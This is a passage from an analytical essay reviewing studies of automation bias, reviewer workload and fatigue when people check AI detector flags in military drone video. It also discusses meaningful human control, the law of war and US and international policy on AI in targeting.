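The high rates of algorithm aversion probably result from how Kahn and colleagues counted rounds. They write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a cadet's first answer, but their total of 516 is close to what they would get by counting every easier round with AI advice. Four of the nine equally likely conditions included AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have had about 524 such rounds. If about half of that advice was correct, the cadets "rejected" correct advice nearly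 nine times in ten. In most of those cases, they had probably already given the correct answer and had nothing to change.

The nearly equal rates don't show that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms, because the cadets were better at the task and correct advice would have matched their answers more often. A fair measure would count only the rounds in which a person was wrong, the AI was right and the person refused to switch. Kahn and colleagues warn that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the machine.

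The paper also gives two sets of switching rates without explaining why those in the text are about half those in the tables. The text may count only some of the changes, such as those towards wrong advice. The tables more likely give the overall rate, because the earlier nine-country study also reports 23% in its table. In both sets, cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often than the public.

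### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI taught the cadets to trust it appropriately. The cadets did know more about AI than the public. More of them saw benefits in it, but more also thought it dangerous. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public clearly agreed.

The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation, that many of the public couldn't do the task. They got 52% of the practice pictures right, and with only two possible answers, guessing would get about half right. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, even bad advice, and isn't meaningfully ignoring the evidence. The cadets could see the right answer more often, so they had a reason to stick with it.

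The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI knowledge, attitudes to AI, age and sex. But the practice score came from five pictures, so it depends heavily on luck, particularly for people who are guessing, and adjusting for it can't remove much of the difference in skill. In the same analysis, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it didn't predict who followed wrong advice. If education about AI had protected the cadets, more knowledgeable participants should have followed wrong advice less often, though the measures may have been too crude to detect this.

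Other differences between the groups could also matter. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample. The cadets all studied at one American academy, which selects its students, and they took the survey three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay matters little because the pictures stayed the same and most people still know little about AI. But only an experiment that trained some cadets and not others could show that training caused the difference, and they say they can't prove that it did.

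The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the public took almost no notice of the description. Kahn and colleagues see this as justified confidence, and it is sensible to give more weight to a tested system. In this experiment, however, the "well-tested" adviser was right no more often than the one described as still in training. Thompson's point applies here, since the description changed the cadets' trust without any change in the advice. An officer who introduces a detector as thoroughly tested could make reviewers accept more of its flags, whether or not they were correct.

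Neither group clearly favoured AI advice over human advice. According to the figures in the text, cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% of rounds with human advice, while members of the public did so in 12.1% and 11.1%. Much of what the paper calls automation bias may therefore be a readiness to take advice from any source.

The experiment differs from drone video review in several ways. Its participants judged still pictures of aircraft, one at a time, and none was a working analyst. They also gave an answer in every round, so the experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person misses an armed truck because no flag appeared. Still, the results suggest that wrong advice fairly rarely changes people's answers when they can do the task themselves and have already answered.

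### The nine-country study

The public participants came from a larger survey experiment reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024). About 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom did the same aircraft task.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no experience of AI to distrust it, those with a little to trust it too much, and those with a lot to trust it sensibly. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% and then fell to 16% at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

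The curve fits their prediction, but the measure counts switches towards correct and wrong advice alike. It therefore doesn't show that the most knowledgeable people distinguished good advice from bad. They might just have been more stubborn. The estimate for the top of the index also depends on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly and the average index score was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

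People took the AI's advice more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points, and a little less often if they had done better in practice. Both are reasonable ways to use advice. People changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they preferred the AI to a human. Horowitz and Kahn suspect that people expect an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than an inexperienced person.

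The index is of limited use for choosing reviewers. Its highest and lowest estimates are only nine points apart, and testing how well candidates recognise weapons in drone video would be more informative than asking how much they have read about AI.

### Instant and delayed advice

Participants in the aircraft experiments gave an answer before they saw any advice, but a reviewer usually sees the flag before the truck or at the same time. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, tested the effects of giving advice at different times.

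Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets and watched the view from a simulated drone as it flew over dim countryside. Objects came into view one at a time, and 20 of the 50 in each block were targets. A marker appeared over each object and turned red if the AI classified it as a target or blue if it didn't. Participants had two and a half seconds to press a button for "target" or "not a target". They knew that the AI made mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

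In half of the blocks, the colour appeared immediately and the AI was programmed to be right 78% of the time. In the other half, the colour appeared 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later and the AI was right 90% of the time.

| | Instant advice, 78% reliable | Delayed advice, 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
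| Overall accuracy these figures imply | about 79% | about 87% |

When the instant advice was wrong, people did no better than chance. Baker and colleagues call this "blind compliance". They believe delayed advice gave people time to form their own impression first, so a wrong colour made them hesitate instead of obeying.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because the delayed advice was also more reliable. Separating the two effects would have required delayed advice that was 78% reliable or instant advice that was 90% reliable. Participants caught a larger share of the errors in the more reliable advice, which goes against the idea that people overlook more of a reliable system's errors. But the delay may have hidden an effect of reliability, or reliability may have hidden an effect of the delay.

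A third possibility is that some people answered before the delayed colour appeared, so wrong advice couldn't have misled them. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. The marker turned white after two seconds to warn that time was running out. If it did so in both conditions, the delayed colour was visible for only 0.4 to 1.1 seconds.

The paper also contradicts itself about the participants' workload. It says in one place that the scene was equally dark in every block to keep the workload high, but elsewhere it describes alternating blocks of low and high workload. If the first account is right, as the rest of the paper suggests, the results don't show whether people would resist wrong advice better under a lower workload. No one did the task without the AI, so the results also don't show how hard the task was for an unaided person.

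If the AI made errors at its programmed rates, having a person make the final decision as a safeguard did little to improve overall accuracy. People with instant advice were right about one percentage point more often than the AI alone. People with delayed advice were right almost three points less often than the AI, because they rejected correct advice as well as wrong advice. However, the deadline of two and a half seconds was extreme, and most participants were probably new to the task.

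Baker and colleagues also tested whether more reviewers would help. They combined the participants' recorded answers into simulated teams, weighting each answer by how quickly the person had responded. When the instant advice was wrong, teams of eight were right only 74% of the time. Everyone had seen the same wrong colour, so many of them made the same mistake and combining their votes didn't cancel it out. With delayed advice, the simulated teams of eight were right every time.

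That second figure needs caution. If eight people each have a 61.1% chance of being right and their errors are independent, a simple majority will be right about 73% of the time, so something besides independent judgement must have raised it to 100%. The millions of simulated decisions also came from the same 17 people, and no actual team discussed an object. The warning about shared errors is more convincing. A second reviewer who sees the same box and label as the first is a much weaker check than one who sees only the video.

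### Deciding before seeing the label

An obvious remedy is to make reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the detector's label. The experiments so far are encouraging but don't test this properly. In the aircraft experiments, where everyone answered before seeing the advice, people usually kept a correct answer. In the drone experiment, where advice came with the object or soon after it, they did much worse. But the tasks, people and deadlines also differed. A proper test would give some reviewers the label before they answer and others the same label afterwards.

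Suppose software labels vehicles as armed or unarmed and is right 90% of the time, while a reviewer who judges each vehicle before seeing the label is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 78% of the vehicles, and about 2% of those shared answers will be wrong. The reviewer can then take a second look at the 22% on which they disagree. If she instead saw the label first and always accepted it, 10% of the answers would be wrong. In practice, judging first would help less than these figures suggest, because a pipe that the software misclassifies as a gun may well look like one to her too.

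This method works only if the reviewer's first judgement is reasonably accurate. A reviewer who can barely tell the vehicles apart would constantly disagree with the software and often keep a wrong answer. Committing to an answer may also make people more reluctant to change it. The method therefore suits reviewers who have shown that they can do the task unaided. A unit would need to measure both how often they reject correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

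A flag also makes it hard to get an independent opinion from the reviewer. If the detector draws boxes only around suspected armed vehicles, a box reveals the detector's answer even without a label. The designer could put identical boxes around all vehicles, collect the reviewer's answer and then reveal which ones the detector suspects. That would add many boxes on a busy road and lose most of the time the detector was supposed to save. A compromise would be to use this method only when people may nominate a flagged vehicle for a strike, where a few extra seconds matter less than a mistake.

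### Explaining the flag

The other common proposal is to have the software explain its flags. Thompson lists transparency as one of the rational grounds for trust, because people can't judge how well a system performs if they can't see what it is doing. An explanation might highlight the part of the picture that led the detector to label the truck "armed". If the pipe is highlighted, the reviewer knows where to look and may see the mistake.

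Explanations can also make a wrong flag more persuasive. The words "long metal object mounted on truck bed" could describe a machine gun or an irrigation pipe, so they don't help a reviewer tell the two apart, but they make the label seem justified. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or take too much mental effort can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Citing a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, they report that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently.

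An explanation is therefore most useful when it includes evidence the reviewer can check. A close-up of the truck bed or earlier footage of someone loading the pipe would help more than a written justification of the label. When the flag is a name on a list, checking the records behind the explanation could take far longer than reading it.

Checking an explanation takes time, even when the flagged object is a truck. If reviewers have 12 seconds for each flag, as in the earlier example, and spend five reading the explanation, they have seven left for the video. An experiment could test whether explanations are worth that time by giving reviewers the same correct and wrong flags with and without explanations, under the same deadline. If reviewers accept more of both kinds of flag when they see explanations, the explanations have made the detector more convincing without helping reviewers tell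 correct flags from wrong ones.

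## Number of video feeds, time per flag and fatigue

Most of the checks described so far take longer than a busy reviewer has. The time she has for each flag depends on how many video feeds she covers, how many flags they produce and how many colleagues share the work. How well she uses that time depends partly on how tired she is, and quiet hours can tire her as much as busy ones.

### Too much work and too little

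When flags arrive faster than a reviewer can check them, she has to leave some waiting, skip some or spend less time on each. A supervisor is least likely to notice the shorter checks, because the number of finished flags still looks good. If the AI flags a truck by a farm, for example, the reviewer may at first stop going back to earlier footage of it. Under more pressure she may stop zooming in on the truck bed, and eventually she may read only the AI's label.

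*Vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something rare, tends to fade during long, monotonous tasks. Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, describes Desmond and Hancock's distinction between active fatigue, which builds up during constant activity, and passive fatigue, which builds up while someone monitors a system that rarely requires action. Saxby and colleagues produced both in a driving simulator. Drivers with passive fatigue were slower to brake and steer in an emergency, while active fatigue had little effect. An analyst watching an empty road for hours is more like the passively fatigued driver, though the size of the effect may differ.

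Passive fatigue could change how people use automation in two ways, according to Lin. They may rely on it to save effort. In an experiment by Neubauer and colleagues, tired drivers were more likely to switch on optional automation even though it didn't improve their driving. Tired people may also lose interest in the automation. A video reviewer who relies on automation to save effort would accept a flag on a truck without looking at the truck, while one who has lost interest might not notice the flag.

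People are also more tempted to stop searching early when targets are rare. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, see this risk for naval operators who search sonar images of the seafloor for threats and quite often find none in a whole set of images. A reviewer whose detector raises one flag an hour has plenty of time to check it, but may have stopped paying attention by the time it appears.

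### Calculating the time for each flag

A unit's staff can work out the most time their reviewers could have for each flag:

seconds per flag = (reviewers on duty × 3,600) ÷ flags per hour

Suppose four reviewers share 120 flags an hour. They have 120 seconds for each, which is enough to enlarge the picture and look at some earlier footage. If flags rise to 600 an hour because the detector's threshold drops or the drones move to a busier area, they have 24 seconds for each. These numbers and the others in this part are invented.

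The formula assumes that one person checks each flag and that reviewers do nothing else. If they spend a quarter of the hour on breaks, messages and unflagged video, the time per flag falls from 24 seconds to 18. If the unit also wants two people to judge every flag separately, each of them has nine seconds per flag.

Staff can also turn the formula round to find how many reviewers they need:

reviewers needed = (flags per hour × seconds for a proper check) ÷ 3,600

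If a proper check takes a minute, 600 flags an hour require 10 reviewers who never pause, or 14 if they spend a quarter of their time on other things. The checking time is hard to estimate because none of the experiments discussed here measured how long people need to check a flag properly, and the time will differ between a truck in clear daylight and one that is a few pixels wide. A unit would have to time its own reviewers on its own footage, without a deadline.

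The number of feeds per person matters mainly because it affects how many flags each person must review. A reviewer with five feeds over empty desert, each raising two flags an hour, has six minutes for each flag. A reviewer with one feed over a city that raises 200 flags an hour has 18 seconds. A limit of four feeds per person would forbid the first arrangement and permit the second. Some limit on feeds still makes sense if reviewers must also find targets that the detector missed, because nobody can search five pictures at once.

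Probasco reported that Army leaders had a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. By the same formula, each member of a 20-person cell would have 72 seconds per decision if all 20 did nothing but decide. If only five of them reviewed flags, each would have 18 seconds.

### What an hourly average hides

Flags tend to arrive in bursts, for instance when a drone passes over a market or a convoy. Suppose that half of the 120 flags in an hour arrive within five minutes. The four reviewers then have 20 seconds for each of those 60 flags and 220 seconds for each of the others, although the average over the hour is still 120 seconds per flag.

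If a proper check takes a minute, the reviewers can check only 20 flags during the burst, which leaves 40 waiting when it ends, even though the reviewers are busy for only half the hour and the unit looks overstaffed. If they take the flags in order, they start on the last one about nine minutes after it arrived, and they need nearly 14 minutes to clear the whole queue. By then the truck may have driven away, or someone may have acted on the flag without waiting for the review.

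The reviewers could avoid the queue by spending 20 seconds on each flag instead of a minute. An hourly report would then show no delay and a comfortable average, even though they had rushed half the checks. Staff can find out whether flags waited or reviewers rushed by recording when each flag appeared, when a reviewer opened it and when she decided, and then looking at the busiest five minutes.

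### Controlling several drones at once

Much of the research on divided attention concerns people who control drones as well as watch their video. At the Naval Postgraduate School, McGuire and Monarrez observed operators of the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone, for *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations* (2021). Five of the six operators violated airspace when they managed more than one drone. There was also a collision, and operators misdiagnosed some faults and overlooked others. They said they struggled to avoid tunnel vision while dealing with an emergency. Their pupils were wider when they managed more than one drone, which McGuire and Monarrez interpreted as a sign of higher cognitive load.

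McGuire and Monarrez conclude that ScanEagle operators aren't ready to control several drones at once, though they say one person can control up to 12 when the aircraft are more automated. In the scenarios they describe, each operator had four simulated aircraft that suffered engine failures, uncontrolled climbs or other emergencies. This is a severe test of flying, and the poster that presents the results doesn't include how often operators violated airspace with a single drone. It would be sensible for a unit to keep flag review separate from flying, since an engine failure will take all of an operator's attention. The study can't be used to set a limit for someone who only watches video.

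Lin's experiment held the number of drones at four and changed how much else people had to do. For an hour, 101 students supervised the simulated drones while answering messages, responding to warning lights and comparing numbers. Their two main tasks involved pictures. In one, they had 30 seconds to count diamond symbols. In the other, they had 20 seconds to judge whether the software had correctly marked enemy tanks, rather than allied ones, before they authorised a weapon. The software recommended an answer in both tasks and was right 80% of the time.

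Half of the students had far more side tasks than the rest. Lin gives the rates as 14 and 6 tasks a minute, although the listed side tasks come to about 14 and 2. The busier students rated their workload at 57 out of 100, compared with 46 for the others, and ended the hour more distressed. They were 77% accurate on the picture tasks, compared with 81% for the others. Both groups rated their performance about equally highly, so the busier students may not have noticed that they were less accurate. The less busy students seemed to lose interest over the hour, a sign of passive fatigue, though that result just missed statistical significance.

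Accuracy on the tank task averaged about 76%, so students would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Some probably rejected correct advice, and others ran out of time. Students with more side tasks also followed the software less often on this task, in 70% of cases instead of 75%. Part of this drop may reflect missed deadlines rather than scepticism, because when the software needed the student's consent, Lin's formula counted a timed-out decision as not following the advice.

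Any calculation of a reviewer's time should therefore include her messages and reports, even if each takes only a few seconds. Lin's results don't show whether four feeds are too many, because every student had four. They also don't show the effects of a full shift, because an hour is too short.

### Who fills in the label

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, also gave each person four drones, but varied how much the software did. The analysis covers 41 people, most of whom had little or no experience with drones. In each mission, the drones photographed 24 soldiers and other objects, and each picture had to be labelled friendly, enemy or neutral. The software mislabelled two of the pictures, except in the manual condition, where it offered no labels. It also failed to photograph two other targets, which people could find by watching the video.

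In the "advice" condition, the software suggested a label and the person entered one. In "consent", it filled in the label and the person confirmed or changed it. In "veto", it filled in and confirmed the label, and the person could go back and correct it.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
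| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong convoy route, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In each five-minute mission, people had 12.5 seconds per picture while also watching four videos. At that pace, having the label already filled in, as it was under consent and veto, produced significantly better identification, lower workload and less distress than manual labelling or advice. Advice saved almost no work, because people still had to look at each picture and choose a label from the menu.

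The higher scores don't show that people supervised the software well. If the score covers all 26 targets, someone who did nothing in the veto condition would have identified 85% of them, about what people achieved when they labelled every picture themselves. People corrected the fewest wrong labels under veto, and also found the fewest targets that the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues contradict themselves about which condition was best for correcting labels. They write in their results that corrections became rarer with each increase in automation, but in their discussion that consent did best. Each mission had only two wrong labels, so the ranking would be uncertain anyway.

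The researchers recommend consent for identifying targets, because it lightened the work and kept the person involved in each decision. But when a flag could lead to a strike, a pre-filled label is also the easiest kind to confirm without looking. A unit that adopts consent should at least give reviewers much more than 12.5 seconds. The missions lasted five minutes, so they can't show how many feeds someone could handle for a whole shift. Everyone had four feeds, so the results also don't show that four is the right number.

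### When the software explains more

People who divide their attention have less of it for explanations. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory in which people supervised a convoy of three vehicles. They had a map, messages and several camera views, and looked for targets as the convoy moved. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of them wrong, and different groups saw different amounts of its reasoning. The researchers measured complacency, or checking the automation too little, partly by how often people accepted a wrong suggestion.

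In the first experiment, people had information about their current route but not about the alternative. Seeing the agent's reasons made them less complacent. But when the agent added ambiguous information, they became more complacent again, their performance fell and their trust matched the agent's reliability less well. Perhaps they couldn't tell what the extra information meant and had no time to find out, so they accepted the agent's suggestion.

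In the second experiment, people had information about both routes, and the agent's reasoning had little effect. Differences between individuals seemed to matter more. Explanations may therefore help most when people can't see the relevant facts for themselves, though a reviewer of video usually can. Neither experiment tested how many camera views a person could watch.

### A day and a night awake

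Smith and colleagues kept trained naval operators awake for about 24 hours to see how fatigue affected their work with automatic cues. The operators searched realistic sonar images of the seafloor for a particular type of object. Software drew dashed circles around possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle and rated their confidence in each object they reported. Some circles were false alarms, and some targets had no circle. The software's error rates, which are secret, stayed the same throughout.

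The researchers analysed data from 36 operators, who each did four sessions, starting at about 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. One of the first two sessions had no cues. The researchers forbade caffeine and naps.

| | Rested, no cues | Rested, with cues | After midnight, with cues | Next morning, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79% | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Time taken | 89 min | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |
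| Wrong cues accepted | – | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Correct cues rejected | – | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.17 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the cues (1 to 7) | – | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

The operators found about as many targets at the end as at the beginning, and took 30 minutes less. They also judged the cues about as well as before. However, they became worse at knowing when they were wrong. In the row on confidence, a score of 1 means that operators were always more confident in their correct detections than in their false alarms, and 0.5 means that their confidence did not distinguish between the two. The score fell from 0.75 to 0.70, mainly because they grew more confident in their false alarms, while their confidence in correct detections hardly changed.

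The decline is small and the statistical evidence for it is only moderate, but operators can easily pass this kind of error on to others. In the Navy, operators' confidence ratings help determine what the service sends to investigate an object. If a tired reviewer of drone video mistakes a pipe for a gun and reports it with more confidence than she would have that morning, the people who receive her report cannot tell that she is less reliable than she sounds. The operators did know they were tired, since their sleepiness ratings rose from about 4 to 8 on a 9-point scale.

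The experiment can't show that the cues were what kept detection steady, because no one worked without cues while tired. Smith and colleagues doubt that they were. Operators in an earlier study kept up their performance through a night without cues, so experience with the task is a more likely explanation. The cues also didn't improve detection in rested operators.

The tired sessions always came last, so practice may have hidden some loss of performance, and repeated use of imperfect cues may have reduced trust even without fatigue. Smith and colleagues favour fatigue as the explanation for the lower trust, partly because operators' sense of familiarity with the cues didn't change. That is fairly weak evidence, since people can come to distrust a system without feeling that they know it better. With only five main targets in each session, a small drop in detection would have been hard to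 see.

These results don't justify a 24-hour shift. Sessions averaged less than two hours, and the operators had time between them to go home or watch television. Their sleepiness ratings were almost identical before and after each session, so hours awake seem to have tired them more than the searching did. A supervisor planning a night shift should therefore ask when people last slept as well as when they came on duty. Getting a second opinion on confident judgements made at the end of a long night would also be sensible.

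No one yet knows how long a reviewer can safely work without a break. None of these experiments had people watch continuously for anywhere near the 6 to 11 hours Shanahan described. They therefore provide no basis for a limit of four or eight hours, though such a limit might be reasonable on other grounds.

### Automation that takes over when work piles up

Hiring enough staff for the busiest five minutes of an hour is expensive, and most of them would be idle the rest of the time. An alternative is *adaptive automation*, which Frame and Boydstun studied for the Air Force. It could cover the bursts by switching automated help on, and counter boredom by switching it off in quiet periods so that people have more to do.

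The designer has to decide what triggers the change. The trigger can be an event, such as the queue reaching 20 flags, or a drop in the person's performance, which prompted the offers of help in Ranes and colleagues' experiment with Army aviators. It can also be a bodily sign of load, such as wider pupils. For reviewing flags, the queue is probably the best trigger because the software can count it exactly. A drop in accuracy is hard to detect when nobody knows yet which flags were right, and bodily signs aren't reliable enough.

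*Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019), a South Korean study, describes a control station that adapted to its operator. Thirty people supervised six simulated drones that flew themselves. Whenever a drone reached a marked area, the person had to decide whether a photograph contained a target and click a button, in some cases to fire. The station recommended which drone to deal with first, based on where the person was looking, how much time each drone had left and how quickly that person usually worked. It also displayed the remaining time and changed the colour of a drone's panel as time ran out. It didn't do any of the tasks itself, so it was a milder form of help than automation that takes over.

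With the adaptive station, people completed 97.3% of the tasks instead of 95.4%, and got 90.4% of all tasks right instead of 88.4%. They took 2.9 seconds per task instead of 3.2. They got about 93% of their completed tasks right with either station. The adaptive station therefore seems to have helped people get to more pictures in time, but not to judge them more accurately.

Even these small gains may be partly due to practice. According to the description of the procedure, everyone used the ordinary station first and the adaptive one second, but according to the results, the order was random. Pupils were about 3% narrower with the adaptive station, which suggests a lighter mental load, but its coloured panels may also have changed how much light reached the eye. People liked the colour changes best and found the recommended order much less useful.

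Lim and colleagues also calculated *fan-out*, an estimate of how many drones one person can operate, by dividing the time available for the tasks by the time people needed. It rose from 3.0 to 3.3. That isn't a safe number of feeds for a reviewer, because each task required only a glance at a photograph, and people were given 170 of them in ten minutes, about one every 3.5 seconds. If every check took a minute, the same division would give a far smaller number.

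For the Naval Postgraduate School dissertation *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, Rowan (2023) tested 120 people in three experiments with a NASA simulation in which people do several tasks at once. Workload stayed higher for a while after a task passed between manual and automatic control. People have to notice when the automation has taken over a task, and find out what it has been doing when they get the task back. Rowan also discusses how people can have trouble telling which mode the system is in, and the problem of help that arrives late.

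A system that switches often could therefore add to the load it was supposed to reduce. Designers can make it switch less by using different limits for turning the help on and off. For example, help might start when 20 flags are waiting and stop only when fewer than five are left. With four reviewers and one-minute checks, 20 flags take five minutes to check, so the help would start before the delay became very long. Rowan's result supports switching less often but doesn't show what the limits should be.

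It is also unclear what the automation should take over. If it began accepting flags when the queue grew, people would lose control of the decisions when they were busiest, and the veto condition suggests they would correct few of its mistakes afterwards. If it raised the threshold for flagging instead, the queue would shrink, but the detector would miss more armed trucks just when the area was full of vehicles. It would be safer for the software to put the most urgent flags first, call in another reviewer, and mark the remaining flags as unchecked so that nobody could nominate them for a strike.

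## What meaningful human control asks of a reviewer

If every flag must be checked before anyone can nominate it for a strike, a person has at least looked at each nominated truck. Many critics of AI in targeting say that looking isn't enough and call for meaningful human control. Campaigners introduced the phrase for weapons that choose their own targets, and governments have written most of the new rules for those weapons too. The reviewer's software only recommends targets, so only some of the rules apply to her work.

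### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group asked what kind of control the government meant. Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over each attack. Later that year it set out three requirements. The people responsible should have enough information, including why a particular object was suggested as a target. A person should have to take a deliberate step to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack should be accountable for the result.

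The demand for reasons matters most to a reviewer of flags. The label "armed vehicle" gives her the software's conclusion, but the evidence for it is in the picture, and she needs time to look. In 2016, Article 36 added that people aren't really in control if they press a "fire" button because a computer indicates that they should, without a clear understanding of the situation. Because the group didn't say how much understanding would be enough, governments could easily discuss "meaningful human control", but a unit would have trouble applying it.

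The main philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from their own way of making decisions and that way responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to whole systems of people, machines and procedures, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

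The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The second, *tracing*, requires that its actions lead back to at least one person among its designers and users who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A well-designed system could meet both conditions without a person in the loop, while a badly designed one could fail both even if a person clicked "accept" every time.

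### Twenty seconds and a yellow box

Suppose the pickup by the farm has a yellow box around it and the label "armed vehicle", and the reviewer has 20 seconds to review it. One way to check the tracking condition is to change one fact about the truck and ask who could respond to the change.

| What changes | The detector | The reviewer, in 20 seconds | People who handle the target later |
|---|---|---|---|
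| The gun is a pipe | Yes, if its training covered such objects | Yes, if she enlarges the truck bed | Only if they look at the picture again |
| Children are sitting in the back | Only if someone built it to detect them | Yes, if they are visible | Yes, if they watch the live feed |
| The truck belongs to an ally | No | Probably not, because she needs other sources | Yes, if they check who owns it |
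| The driver is trying to surrender | No | Perhaps | Only if someone is still watching |

The system as a whole can respond to more of these facts than the reviewer can. It would be unreasonable to demand that she establish in 20 seconds who owns a truck when intelligence staff can do so later. But the people after her may never look at the truck bed, so she should first check the pipe and anything else that nobody is likely to check again.

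Tracing depends more on what people knew before the flag appeared. The developer knows how often the detector was wrong on test footage, but has probably never heard of this farm. The reviewer knows that someone may blame her, but may not know what share of flags is correct in this area. The commander accepts responsibility for the strike and knows the detector mainly from a briefing. Between them they may know enough, but the condition requires one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. The commander could become that person without using any of the reviewer's 20 seconds if, before approving the threshold, he learned how the detector and the reviewers perform on similar footage.

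The account is more useful for finding weaknesses in human control than for deciding how much control is enough. A reviewer who spots nine pipes in ten responds to the relevant reason most of the time, but the account doesn't settle whether that is often enough. People can also disagree about which reasons are relevant.

### What the law of war requires

The law of war (international humanitarian law) applies to every attack, whatever software people use. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if they learn that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. The protocol also requires them to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt.

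The United States and Turkey are not parties to the protocol. All sides in any conflict must still distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the law sets no minimum review time. If the truck is firing at a convoy, the reviewer may have only 20 seconds. If it is parked and the drone can circle for an hour, a 20-second review is hard to defend. A long queue of flags is a weaker excuse for a short review than enemy fire, because the unit's staff chose the flagging threshold and the number of reviewers.

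These duties fall on the people who plan or decide on the attack, and the reviewer usually does neither. Her check is one way the commander verifies the target. If he knows that reviewers are rushing, he can't easily claim to have done everything feasible just because one of them clicked "accept".

### The American standard

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department has never defined "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. Human Rights Watch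 (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, criticised the department for keeping the ambiguous wording when it reissued the directive.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that aren't weapon systems. On a plain reading, it therefore doesn't cover a detector that marks trucks in video from an unarmed surveillance drone, or a platform for analysts such as the Maven Smart System. It would apply if the same detector were part of an armed drone that fires only at targets an operator has selected, which the directive calls a semi-autonomous weapon. A reviewer could do the same job on both drones, but the rule about human judgement would apply only on the armed one.

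The policy may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not released one by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. The same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the relevant sections as covering military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they might apply to the reviewer's software.

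The US military revised its targeting manual in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but the 2018 edition is still the newest that the public can read. Bloomberg reporters saw the latest version, and NDTV published their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

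### International texts

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closest to describing the reviewer's problem. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its training clause, under which people who use military AI or approve its use should understand its abilities and limits well enough to make judgements that fit the context and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The clause applies to military AI in general, including decision-support systems. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and the clause doesn't cover how much time a trained person should have.

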